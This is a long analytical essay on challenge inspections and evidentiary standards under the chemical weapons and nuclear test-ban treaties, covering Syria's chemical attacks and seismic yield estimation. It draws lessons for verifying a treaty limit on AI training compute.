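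Each of these items would be weak evidence in court. The paediatrician's report is hearsay from an unnamed source, the chemical may have other uses, and factories work at night for many reasons. (The hosts later explain that the complex has a waste-treatment plant that runs around the clock.) Together the three items are much stronger than any one of them, because they come from independent sources and support the same suspicion. In the scenario, the president requests an inspection, and the council lacks the votes to stop it.

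The official instructions to the inspectors mention only "a report by a U.S. citizen and photographs". They omit the telephone intercept, arguably the best evidence of the three, presumably because the Americans did not want to reveal that they could listen in. The treaty allows the omission, but the council and the world therefore see a weaker case than the one that persuaded the president.

The inspection goes badly. The hosts use the full 108 hours. They send all the workers home, supposedly to give the inspectors more freedom, and then have trouble finding keys. In a research laboratory with fifteen rooms, they let the team enter only five, chosen at random by number, and all five are empty. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area, but the hosts refuse access because its number was not drawn. They also refuse samples from some drums of waste and offer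 treated waste water instead, which contains no banned chemicals. Afterwards Erehwon's deputy foreign minister calls the inspection frivolous and demands compensation.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the laboratory search was. If one of the fifteen rooms held illegal work, a random choice of five would include it only one time in three. Suppose an analyst was 70 per cent sure beforehand that there was such a room. After five empty rooms, she should still be 61 per cent sure:

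(0.7 × 2/3) / (0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3) ≈ 0.61

Several participants argued that the inspectors should have walked past all fifteen rooms with the doors open before choosing five. Tucker reports that random selection works best where the rooms look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. It suits racks of AI chips better than laboratories. If a secret run occupied a tenth of the racks in a large hall, a random sample of twenty would include at least one rack used for the run 88 per cent of the time. The inspectors would still need a way to tell what that rack had been used for.

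### Lessons from British trials

Erehwon was fictional, but several governments had held practice inspections on their own territory. At the workshop, John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarised what Britain had learned from trials at government sites, some of them highly sensitive. His most important conclusion was that the owners of even the most secret building can allow some form of access if they prepare carefully. This is evidence that challenge inspections can be compatible with military secrecy, but Britain supported the treaty and was inspecting itself, so the trials show only what a willing host can do.

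The trials also showed how much an inspection depends on the participants' behaviour. Hosts did better to admit that they did not know an answer than to guess, since a wrong answer looked like a lie. But when hosts were too helpful, the inspectors suspected that they were being led. In one British exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had secret instructions to collect intelligence. The hosts shut him in a small room for the whole inspection, so he called a press conference and announced that they were hiding something. The spying and the concealment were unrelated to chemical weapons, but both would have affected how outsiders judged the result.

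Walker advised inspectors to look for anomalies and follow paper trails, because a factory that makes something secretly still has to buy ingredients and pay overtime. A developer training a model secretly would likewise have to buy chips and electricity. Forensic computing would be the central skill for an AI inspectorate, but the OPCW did not recruit experts in it, and Tucker's participants expected OPCW inspectors to examine hard disks only as far as their general knowledge allowed.

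### Why nobody has asked

By August 2002, when Tucker published the proceedings, no state had requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at the Guantánamo Bay naval base.

There is no public report of a request since then either, up to December 2026. This silence is fairly good evidence, because a request goes to all 41 governments on the council, and the workshop participants expected anything the council knew to leak. The nearest thing to an exception is Ukraine's request in July 2025 for an OPCW investigation of Russia, which, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*, reached the council at the start of a four-day meeting. A challenge inspection would have begun within days or weeks. Sixteen months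 later, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain praised an investigation that Ukraine had carried out itself and was still calling for the OPCW to identify those responsible. (The OPCW has investigated chemical attacks elsewhere by other procedures.)

Governments may avoid requesting challenge inspections because they want to protect their intelligence sources. The treaty lets them submit a vague request, but inspectors with 84 hours to search a site of several hundred acres need to know which building to look in. The accuser's observer can tell them in confidence, but the accuser must then trust them with the secret. Even then, the choice of building may reveal to the host that someone has talked. This must discourage some requests, but it doesn't explain why governments make public accusations without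 requesting an inspection, since the accused can also learn from a public accusation that someone has been watching.

Fear of retaliation is also a plausible explanation. A state that demands entry to a rival's chemical plant can expect a demand for entry to one of its own military bases. Tucker lists this consideration but gives no example of a government that held back because of it, and governments would be unlikely to admit it. Participants in the workshop said that some of the least informative briefings in practice inspections came from American military sites, which suggests that the United States did not look forward to a real inspection.

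The risk that an inspection finds nothing probably matters most. Tucker's experts doubted that a violator would ever let inspectors into a room full of chemical shells, because refusing entry would do it less political damage than the discovery. At most, they expected inspectors to find a "whiff of cordite" rather than a smoking gun. The accuser would then have used up political influence to get an ambiguous report, and the accused would claim vindication, as Erehwon did. In the laboratory example, the analyst's estimate fell only from 70 to 61 per cent, but newspapers will not report that. A government can avoid this risk by merely repeating its accusation.

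This effect also grows with time. The participants observed that after five years without a challenge inspection, people expected the first one to expose a clear violation. Governments therefore wait for overwhelming evidence, and each year of waiting makes a routine request look more extraordinary. Some participants wanted to break this habit by lowering the political and evidentiary threshold, and the group thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy. But they also thought that a request about something trivial would be counterproductive, and that an unfounded one could hurt the treaty as much as no requests at all.

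Softer alternatives to a challenge inspection make it easier to wait. In January 2026 inspectors visited a Syrian military base that held undeclared items, some of which might have counted as chemical weapons. The OPCW (2026) reports that it had agreed with the Syrian authorities to postpone the visit in 2025 because nobody could guarantee the team's security, and that it advised them to keep the items safe where they were in the meantime. This approach works with a cooperative host, and a formal challenge would have been needlessly hostile. It can be very slow when the parties are at odds. Russia asked the OPCW in July 2025 for technical assistance in investigating an alleged Ukrainian chemical attack in occupied Donetsk. Six months later the two sides were still discussing the legal and organisational details of a visit, a Russian official told the state-owned outlet Sputnik in *Russia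 Negotiating OPCW Expert Visit to Donbass for 6 Months* (2026). Britain has taken a still softer approach to allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan, asking Sudan in a November statement to investigate itself.

Soft alternatives explain why nobody needed to challenge a cooperative Syria, but they explain much less about Iran in 2002, where years of accusations had not resolved the dispute. It seems more likely that accusers held back there because they risked their credibility if an inspection found nothing, and also because they might expose intelligence sources or provoke retaliation. If so, a low standard of evidence in an AI agreement would not by itself produce inspections. The agreement would also have to make requests routine, perhaps through a yearly quota that states are expected to use, or trigger inspections automatically.

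### Whether an unused right still deters

Challenge inspections may be useful even though none has ever been requested. John Bolton, then the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in January 2002 that they served "as a deterrent to would-be violators" as well as a means of finding facts. A government that wants to make nerve gas in an undeclared factory has to consider that inspectors could arrive at short notice. It may decide to hide less or to make nothing, and neither decision would show up in the record.

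The argument is sound, but it means that disuse can't show whether the right works, because the right would go unused whether it deterred every violation or states simply ignored it. The accusations help a little to distinguish these cases. If the deterrent had worked perfectly, nobody would have violated the treaty, and the American charges against Iran would all be mistaken. That is possible, but the United States clearly did not believe it, and still did not ask for an inspection.

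Deterrence also depends on what a violator expects. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating the chance of an event that has never happened, adds one imaginary occurrence and one non-occurrence to the record. After 29 years without a request, it gives a chance of 1 in 31, or about 3 per cent, that any of the treaty's 193 members will face a challenge inspection next year. A flagrant violator should expect a higher chance of inspection than the average member, but would still have five days to remove evidence and could withhold access to parts of the site. The workshop participants accepted that challenge inspections were meant to deter, and for that reason thought the first one "long overdue".

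### The search of the *Yinhe*

Finding nothing can be the correct result of an inspection. In July 1993, six months after the Convention opened for signature, the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying two chemicals to Iran that can be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. China denied it. American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, which waited for weeks in the Gulf region, unable to deliver its cargo. The two governments eventually agreed that Saudi and Chinese inspectors would search the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present. By early September the inspectors had established that the chemicals were not on board.

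The United States had described its intelligence as reliable, and after the search it maintained that it had acted in good faith on information from several sources. It refused to apologise or pay compensation, and Chinese commentators still cite the affair as an example of American bullying. China would probably have fared no better under the Convention's rules, which were not yet in force, because an honest mistake is not an abuse. This is an argument for an AI agreement, whose main parties would be the same two countries, to compensate any state that an inspection clears, without requiring proof of bad faith. Compensation would make accusers more careful and give innocent hosts a reason to admit inspectors quickly.

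The search settled the question because the accusation was specific and the ship was small enough to search thoroughly. If the Americans were 70 per cent sure of their information, and such a search would miss the chemicals one time in twenty, finding nothing should have lowered their confidence to about 10 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the laboratory with ten closed doors. An accusation that a warehouse contains thousands of undeclared AI chips is similar to the charge against the *Yinhe*, since inspectors can search the building. The same kind of search would not settle whether a declared data centre trained a forbidden model last spring.

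## Chemical attacks in Syria and the standard of "reasonable grounds"

No government requested a challenge inspection under Article IX even in Syria, where the state used chemical weapons for years and the attacks were widely reported. Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by Asharq Al-Awsat's count. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which left the country for destruction in 2014, according to *Assad's chemical legacy*, an analysis by the Polish defence news site Defence24. Chemical attacks had resumed by April 2014. Other states relied on three investigative bodies, which had to reach most of their findings without visiting the attack sites.

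### The three bodies

The OPCW's Director-General created the Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 on his own authority, without a council vote. According to the International Peace Institute, a think tank in New York, he agreed on its terms with the Syrian government in an exchange of letters. The mission could establish whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon but not who had done it, which presumably made it easier for Syria to consent. It expressed its confidence in different phrases, and it is unclear which is stronger. After three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in one week of March 2017, it concluded that the attackers had "very likely" used sarin on the 24th and chlorine on the 25th, and "more than likely" sarin on the 30th.

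In August 2015 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the perpetrators of attacks that the mission had confirmed or thought likely. The Mechanism graded its evidence as "sufficient" (credible and reliable enough to support a finding), "substantial" (very solid) or "overwhelming" (highly convincing). If the evidence was less than sufficient, it made no finding. These grades are rather loose, but governments could see from them how strong a case was as well as whether it had reached the minimum. The Mechanism attributed six attacks, four to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State.

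Russia's veto ended the Mechanism in 2017, and in June 2018 OPCW members voted to create a replacement inside the organisation, the Investigation and Identification Team. In its first report, OPCW (2020), the team committed to naming a perpetrator only on "reasonable grounds", meaning a sufficient and reliable body of information that would allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone was involved. The team likened this standard to reasonable suspicion and to the International Criminal Court's standard for an arrest warrant. The Executive Council and the Conference (the meeting of all member states), not the team, had the authority to rule that Syria had violated the Convention.

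### The sarin attacks on Ltamenah

The team began with Ltamenah, which rebels held in March 2017. It was close to the front line, and rebel groups had come within five kilometres of the city of Hama. In OPCW (2017), the Fact-Finding Mission had observed that complete, direct and immediate access to a site gives investigators the best chance of collecting evidence. The new team had no access because Syria refused to recognise it. It interviewed 20 people, obtained information from 16 governments, and examined videos, satellite images and the samples the mission had received.

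Other people had held these samples before the OPCW received them. People at the site took a sample from the crater of the 24 March attack two days later, but the OPCW received it only in August. A heavy, cone-shaped piece of metal from the same crater reached the OPCW eleven months after the attack. The team therefore had to reconstruct the chain of custody, the record of who held each item and when. It interviewed people who had collected the items, and it studied videos from the time. A specialised institute confirmed where the videos had been filmed. The team set aside another large fragment because its origin was uncertain and its chain of custody had gaps.

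The cone's shape and thickness indicated that it probably came from the nose of an M4000, a 350-kilogram Syrian bomb with two compartments. The front compartment holds a chemical called DF, and the rear holds isopropanol and hexamine. Before the crew loads the bomb onto an aircraft, a paddle pierces the membrane between the compartments and mixes the contents into sarin. Syria had told the OPCW that by November 2013 it had either destroyed its M4000s or used them as conventional bombs.

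The composition of the sarin also pointed to the Syrian government. DF contains impurities that depend on the raw materials and the production method, and traces of them remain in the finished sarin. The OPCW had samples of DF from Syria's declared stockpile, and a laboratory made sarin from two of them. The resulting mixture of chemicals correlated strongly with the traces from Ltamenah, and the team knew of no other state or group that made sarin in this way. Although Syria's declaration was incomplete, it gave investigators reference material that they later used as evidence against the government.

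Flight data for 30 March came partly from a network of aircraft spotters who warned rebel-held areas of air raids. They reported that an Su-22 warplane had left Shayrat airbase and attacked near Ltamenah at around six in the morning. Other sources reported an Su-22 taking off from Shayrat at 5:36 and returning at 6:03. The base is about 95 kilometres from Ltamenah, so an aircraft flying home at 900 kilometres an hour would have dropped its bomb at about 5:57, which fits the witnesses' accounts. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in that area.

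Witnesses said the impact was quieter than an ordinary bomb's and reported no smell. At least 16 people fell ill after the 24 March attack and at least 60 after the 30 March attack. Medical staff reported pinpoint pupils, a typical sign of nerve agent poisoning.

### The theory of a staged attack

The Syrian government claimed that rebels fabricated chemical attacks to discredit it, and the team tested this claim at length. The team conceded that someone who knew the soil and used the right amount of explosive could have made the craters. The craters therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one and did not help distinguish a competent hoax from an air raid.

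The bomb parts from 30 March were far more informative. Two filling plugs were closed so tightly that specialists struggled to open them. The chemicals inside were characteristic of Syrian sarin, and it is hard to see how a hoaxer could have put them there. A piece of the mixing mechanism still contained grease, as a working paddle would. The fuze appeared to have worked normally on impact. Specialists would have expected a different pattern of damage if someone had blown up an empty bomb on the ground.

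The team also considered whether rebels could have planted contaminated fragments from an old Syrian test range. It found one range that fighters close to Islamic State had approached, but its information was that Syria had tested the M4000 with mustard agent, not sarin. The rebels might instead have captured sarin from the government's stockpile, but the government had always insisted that it never lost control of the stockpile. People who stage an attack for propaganda also want others to hear about it, but the attack of 24 March received almost no publicity, and the OPCW learned of it only while investigating a later sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun.

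The team could find no other plausible explanation for the evidence as a whole. That is far more than reasonable suspicion, and close to what a criminal court requires for a conviction. The team also had some information that only the commander-in-chief could approve the use of chemical weapons, but it declined to go beyond its evidence and say who had ordered these attacks. An AI inspectorate could use a minimum standard like the team's and also grade the strength of the evidence, as the Mechanism did, so that a council considering sanctions would know whether the evidence barely reached the threshold or far exceeded it.

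Sceptics fairly complain that the chemical analysis is in an annex that only member governments may read, and that many sources are anonymous. The team had to protect witnesses and sensitive information, but as a result outsiders must take part of the case on trust. The team also drew no inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate, which was fair to Syria but meant that the refusal did not strengthen the case against it.

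### Chlorine and the dispute over Douma

Chlorine attacks are harder to prove than sarin attacks because chlorine has many ordinary uses, such as purifying water. On 25 March 2017 a cylinder broke through the roof of Ltamenah's underground hospital and released gas that killed a surgeon. A medical expert could not conclude with high confidence from the patients' records alone that chlorine had caused their symptoms, and the samples did not show where the gas came from. The team relied mainly on physical details and witnesses. The hole in the roof was at least 50 centimetres wide, large enough for the cylinder, which was about 38 centimetres wide and had marks from the kind of frame used to drop such cylinders from helicopters. Witnesses saw a helicopter, and the government's opponents had no aircraft in the area. AI chips resemble chlorine in that ordinary businesses own them, so an investigator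 has to show what someone did with them.

The most bitter dispute of the Syrian investigations also concerned chlorine. On 7 April 2018 about 43 people died in Douma, near Damascus, in a building with a gas cylinder on its roof terrace. The Fact-Finding Mission did not reach the site for two weeks. In its final report of March 2019, it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon.

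Two OPCW inspectors disagreed, and their objections leaked during 2019. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had examined the damage at the two places in Douma where cylinders lay. He thought people had more probably placed both cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. The other inspector had complained in a June 2018 internal email that a redrafted interim report overstated the chemical evidence for chlorine and omitted doubts about whether chlorine could explain the victims' symptoms. If Henderson was right, the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syria in response to a staged attack.

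Fernando Arias, the Director-General, replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. He said that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and had lacked much of its evidence, and that the other inspector had left the OPCW before most of the analysis. He stood by the mission's report. Outside experts had found for the report that the damage to the roof terrace was consistent with an impact by the cylinder. The Investigation and Identification Team then re-examined the case, including the possibility of staging. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders.

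Arias's reply dealt more with the inspectors' standing than with their arguments. The team's later investigation is a better answer, and the evidence now clearly favours the explanation that a helicopter dropped the cylinders. But its findings came almost five years after the attack, and until then Russia could quote the OPCW's own staff against the organisation. Experts on an AI inspectorate will also disagree, for example about what a data centre's power readings imply. The inspectorate would do better to publish dissenting opinions with its reports than to risk a leak.

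### A veto and a suspension

Russia vetoed the Mechanism in 2017, within weeks of the Mechanism blaming Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. No state has a veto at the OPCW. *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, explains the voting rules. When the Conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, it needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. The Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members, so abstaining there has the same effect as voting against.

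This difference probably decided whether Syria faced any penalty. In July 2020, three months after the team's findings on Ltamenah, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to show that it was complying with the Convention. Syria missed the deadline. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The motion received 85 per cent of the votes that counted, but it would have received 64 per cent and failed if abstentions had counted.

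According to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), no member state had received this sanction before. It was mild for a government that had bombed a hospital with chlorine, and it came four years after the attack. But it suited a finding made on reasonable grounds, because the OPCW could easily reverse it.

### What inspectors found after Assad

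After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors into places they had never been able to enter. Assad's government had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, while the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. A Syrian diplomat told the Security Council that by January 2026 inspectors had visited 23 sites over eight trips, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

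In August the Syrian authorities destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first since 2014 according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Defence24 reported that the bombs were empty. In November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that a team had identified equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, a Syrian minister said that his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

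These discoveries refute the old government's claim to have declared everything, though they do not prove who bombed Ltamenah. They also show that a clean record at declared sites can mean little. The OPCW had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, and in June 2026 the new government declared another one. The OPCW's earlier reports were accurate, but they covered only the facilities that Syria had chosen to list. Inspectors could likewise find every registered data centre in order while a training run continued at a hidden one.

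Under the 2021 decision, the suspension was to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure the council had demanded, as OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) recalls. The council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026 without waiting for that report. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reported that the OPCW cited a "change in circumstances". The decision to restore the rights had 67 sponsors and passed by consensus, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Weeks later, 19 of the 26 outstanding questions about Syria's original declaration were still open. The council was probably right to reward cooperation, because keeping the penalty would have punished the new government for its predecessor's secrecy while the new government was helping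 to uncover what had been hidden.

### The case for inspecting before the 2018 air strikes

On 14 April 2018, a week after the attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to chemical weapons: the Barzah research centre near Damascus and two sites in the Him Shinshar complex near Homs. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2019 article by Greengarden, a law student, argued that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Intelligence specific enough to choose targets would also have told inspectors where to go.

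The evidence was strong enough to request an inspection, since the Convention requires little more than a sincere concern. Russia alone could not have blocked it. Even under the slow timetable for undeclared sites, inspectors would have been due inside about a week after the request. Syria might well have delayed them further, as it had postponed the first inspection of Barzah, planned for January 2017, by about four weeks on security grounds.

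A challenge inspection of Barzah would probably have achieved little. A 2016 council decision already entitled the OPCW to inspect every building there twice a year, and inspectors had seen nothing suspicious on their most recent visit, in November 2017. Greengarden considers this a reason to doubt the choice of target. But he also notes that Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first inspection, that inspectors did not see all areas, and that a pharmaceutical laboratory could have legitimate uses for chlorine. These points make the clean results less reassuring. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less notice, but Syria could still have used managed access to restrict what inspectors saw, and the chlorine would have been just as hard to interpret.

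Him Shinshar was a more promising place to look for evidence. The Investigation and Identification Team later obtained information that a facility there had stored ingredients for sarin in March 2017. If any were left a year later, inspectors might have found DF, an ingredient with no plausible civilian use, but the missiles may have destroyed it.

No inspection of these sites would have established who attacked Douma, and the three governments also wanted to deter further attacks. Greengarden doubts that air strikes could do that. Syrian aircraft were taking off from Shayrat again within hours of the American missile strike on the base in April 2017. But he also names Douma as the most recent chemical attack, citing an Arms Control Association timeline that runs into 2019, so the 2018 strikes may have had some effect. However, the government had retaken most of the rebel areas around Damascus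 by then and had less reason to use chlorine.

Greengarden's argument is persuasive for Him Shinshar and weak for Barzah. The three governments could have requested an inspection while keeping their missiles ready, and Syria would have openly broken the Convention if it had refused entry. The governments had little to lose by waiting a week, because inspectors could still have looked for the same stocks. Waiting would be riskier with a suspected training run, which could finish within the week and leave the developer free to copy the model anywhere. A rule that requires inspection before force would work much better if the host also had to switch off the chips as soon as another state requested the inspection.

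## Nuclear test bans and the measurement of a numerical limit

The investigators in Syria had to establish what the attackers had used and who they were. With a limit on training compute, investigators also have to establish how much compute a run used. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government can get approval for a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal, and nobody outside the data centre can see the difference. Governments have a similar problem with underground nuclear tests. Distant seismometers record a tremor, and experts have to work out whether it was an explosion and, if so, how large.

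### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley recounts that they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The negotiators never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

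Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. An example with invented figures suggests that the choice between three and seven inspections mattered less than the quality of the seismology. Suppose a country has a hundred ambiguous tremors a year, and four of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random, three inspections have a 12 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven have a 26 per cent chance. If better analysis first rules out eighty of the earthquakes, leaving twenty tremors, three inspections have a 51 per cent chance.

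Better analysis would not have ended the argument, because opponents of a ban could still point to decoupling, in which the evader sets off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. The technique is real, but its effectiveness depends on the geology and on how well the evader builds the cavity. According to Daley, opponents emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters emphasised the difficulty of the work and the consequences of being caught.

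The 2025 AI draft's limit of twenty challenge inspections a year is the same kind of number. Whether twenty is generous depends on how many suspicious buildings there are and how well analysts can narrow the list, and nobody has measured either.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists describe the size of a tremor by its magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one more unit means waves ten times as large. The yield of an explosion is its energy, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. To get from one to the other, seismologists use a formula of this form:

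magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

They find a and b from explosions whose yield they already know. The value of a depends on the test site, because some rock passes on more of an explosion's energy than other rock, and the ground the waves travel through weakens them by different amounts. A formula that works at one site can therefore be badly wrong at another.

Suppose, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, that a treaty limits tests to 100 kilotons. At both the accuser's test site and its rival's, b is 0.8, but a is 4.0 at the accuser's site and 4.4 at the rival's. The rival sets off a bomb that registers magnitude 6.0. If the accuser applies the formula from its own site, it gets

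log₁₀(yield) = (6.0 − 4.0) / 0.8 = 2.5,

which is a yield of 316 kilotons, more than three times the limit. With the right formula, it gets (6.0 − 4.4) / 0.8 = 2, or 100 kilotons, which is legal.

The accuser in this example is sincere and its seismometers work perfectly. Recording more tremors from the same site would not help, because the formula would overestimate every one, and a long series of apparent violations might even look like confirmation. To correct the formula, the accuser needs an explosion of known size at the rival's site, which only the rival can provide.

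Decoupling causes an error in the other direction. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences on how much it can reduce the apparent yield. The largest recorded reduction was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the report's estimate for cavities in other rock was a factor of 20 to 40. A tremor that looks like a 10-ton explosion could therefore come from 10 tons packed tightly into rock, 200 to 400 tons in a rock cavity, or 700 tons in a salt cavity. An analyst who gives only one of these figures is assuming, without having seen the site, whether there was a cavity and what kind of rock it was in.

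### A limit of zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its negotiators understood this to mean any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. CTBTO (2026), a statement by the head of the treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna, counts 187 signatories and 178 ratifications. The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 specific states that must ratify it have not done so. The United States and China have signed but not ratified.

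The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) already runs a monitoring network, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified. They detect tremors, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. The legal limit is zero, so the practical limit is the smallest explosion the network can recognise, and estimates of that vary. The CTBTO gives about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, cite an American estimate that a state wanting to be 90 per cent sure of evading the seismic stations would have to stay below 100 tons. Two experts whom Liang quotes think the network may detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of old ones.

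These figures do not necessarily conflict. The organisation's figure covers what it can identify as consistent with a nuclear test anywhere in the world, the 100-ton figure concerns how confident an evader could be of escaping detection, and the lowest figure applies only to a few well-studied places. But a government could choose whichever figure suits its case. An AI inspectorate that announced it could "detect" hidden runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would invite the same confusion unless it specified where, with what probability, and whether "detect" meant noticing that a site was busy or establishing that it was training a model.

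A total ban on nuclear tests is simpler to enforce than a FLOP limit in one respect, because once investigators know that a nuclear explosion took place, an error in estimating its yield makes no legal difference. The usual false alarm would be mistaking an earthquake or a mining blast for a bomb. Under a FLOP limit, an inspectorate could similarly mistake ordinary use of a model for training, but it could also overestimate the compute used in a lawful training run.

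### Thirty votes for an inspection

If the treaty were in force, a state that noticed a suspicious tremor could first ask the suspected state about it, directly or through the treaty's Executive Council. The suspected state would have 48 hours to answer. As in the chemical treaty, asking first is desirable but optional, so the accuser could request an on-site inspection at once.

The request must rest on information from the monitoring network, on technical information from a state's own national technical means, or on both. FAS's *Article IV*, which sets out the American government's reading of the treaty, describes the dispute behind this rule. Some states wanted to exclude national technical means because they expected the few countries with the best satellites and sensors to use them selectively. The United States insisted on including them, and in return for agreeing, the objecting states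 got a clause requiring states to collect such information in a manner that respects "the sovereignty of States". The United States holds that the clause adds nothing to existing law.

This evidence is admissible, but Chalmers and Wingo of VERTIC, a London research group on verification, note that a state may be unwilling to share it and that other governments may not understand or trust what it shares. The shared network is therefore especially useful to an accuser, because every member can obtain the same raw data and check the claim.

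The list leaves out human sources. A technician's account of a secret test could help a state decide where to point its satellites, but apparently could not support a request by itself. This is defensible for explosions, which shake the ground even if nobody reports them. It would be a bad rule for AI training, where an engineer who worked on a covert run might be the best source available to an accuser.

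The Director-General must pass a request to the suspected state within six hours and ask for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and the inspectors must arrive in the country within six days of its receipt. The treaty allows no separate period for studying the evidence before the vote. Some negotiators wanted a compulsory technical evaluation first, but others objected that some traces of an explosion fade quickly. The council therefore receives whatever explanations and data are available while it deliberates.

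The negotiators argued for a long time about how the council should vote on inspections. One group wanted a red-light rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The other wanted a green-light rule, under which the council must vote to approve an inspection, and some of its members wanted to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 of the council's 51 members. They settled on a green-light rule with 30 votes, so 22 members could block an inspection by abstaining or staying away, even if no one voted against it.

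The rule changes once an inspection has begun, however.

| Decision | What the council must do | If nobody votes |
|---|---|---|
| Begin an inspection | 30 votes in favour | No inspection |
| Continue after the inspectors' progress report, due within 25 days of approval | Nothing, but 26 votes can stop it | It continues |
| Drill for radioactive samples | 26 votes in favour | No drilling |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | 26 votes in favour | No extension |
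| End the inspection early, on the inspectors' advice | Nothing, but 34 votes can keep it going | It ends |

An accuser therefore needs broad support to start an inspection, as does the inspected state to end it early. Drilling, the most intrusive step, needs another vote in favour. An AI agreement could copy this design. Its council might accept weak evidence for letting inspectors count chips and read power meters, then vote again before they examined a developer's code.

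The request must include an estimated location and proposed boundaries for the search. The host must give inspectors access within that area, though it can protect unrelated secrets. It need not accept two inspections at once. The final report contains the inspectors' findings and describes how far the host cooperated. Dissenting inspectors can have their own observations attached, a provision that might have reduced the OPCW's difficulties over Douma. The report must not include a verdict on whether the state violated the treaty. As under the chemical treaty, the council has to "address" that question, and each government judges for itself.

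The penalties for abuse are harsher than in the chemical treaty. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend the accuser's rights to request inspections and to sit on the council. A request that only falls short of 30 votes carries no penalty. Combining these penalties with a green-light rule seems overcautious, because the rule already prevents most abusive inspections and the penalties mainly give a nervous government another reason not to request one.

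### The tremor of 22 June 2020

None of these procedures was available when the United States accused China of a secret test. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said it had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide its explosions. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the 1996 treaty. In 2019 the State Department had written only that China had "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, without concluding that it had violated anything.

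The monitoring organisation replied the same day that its network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed that finding.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, claimed a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had measured an explosion of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything else. He argued that the signal did not fit mining blasts and was entirely inconsistent with an earthquake.

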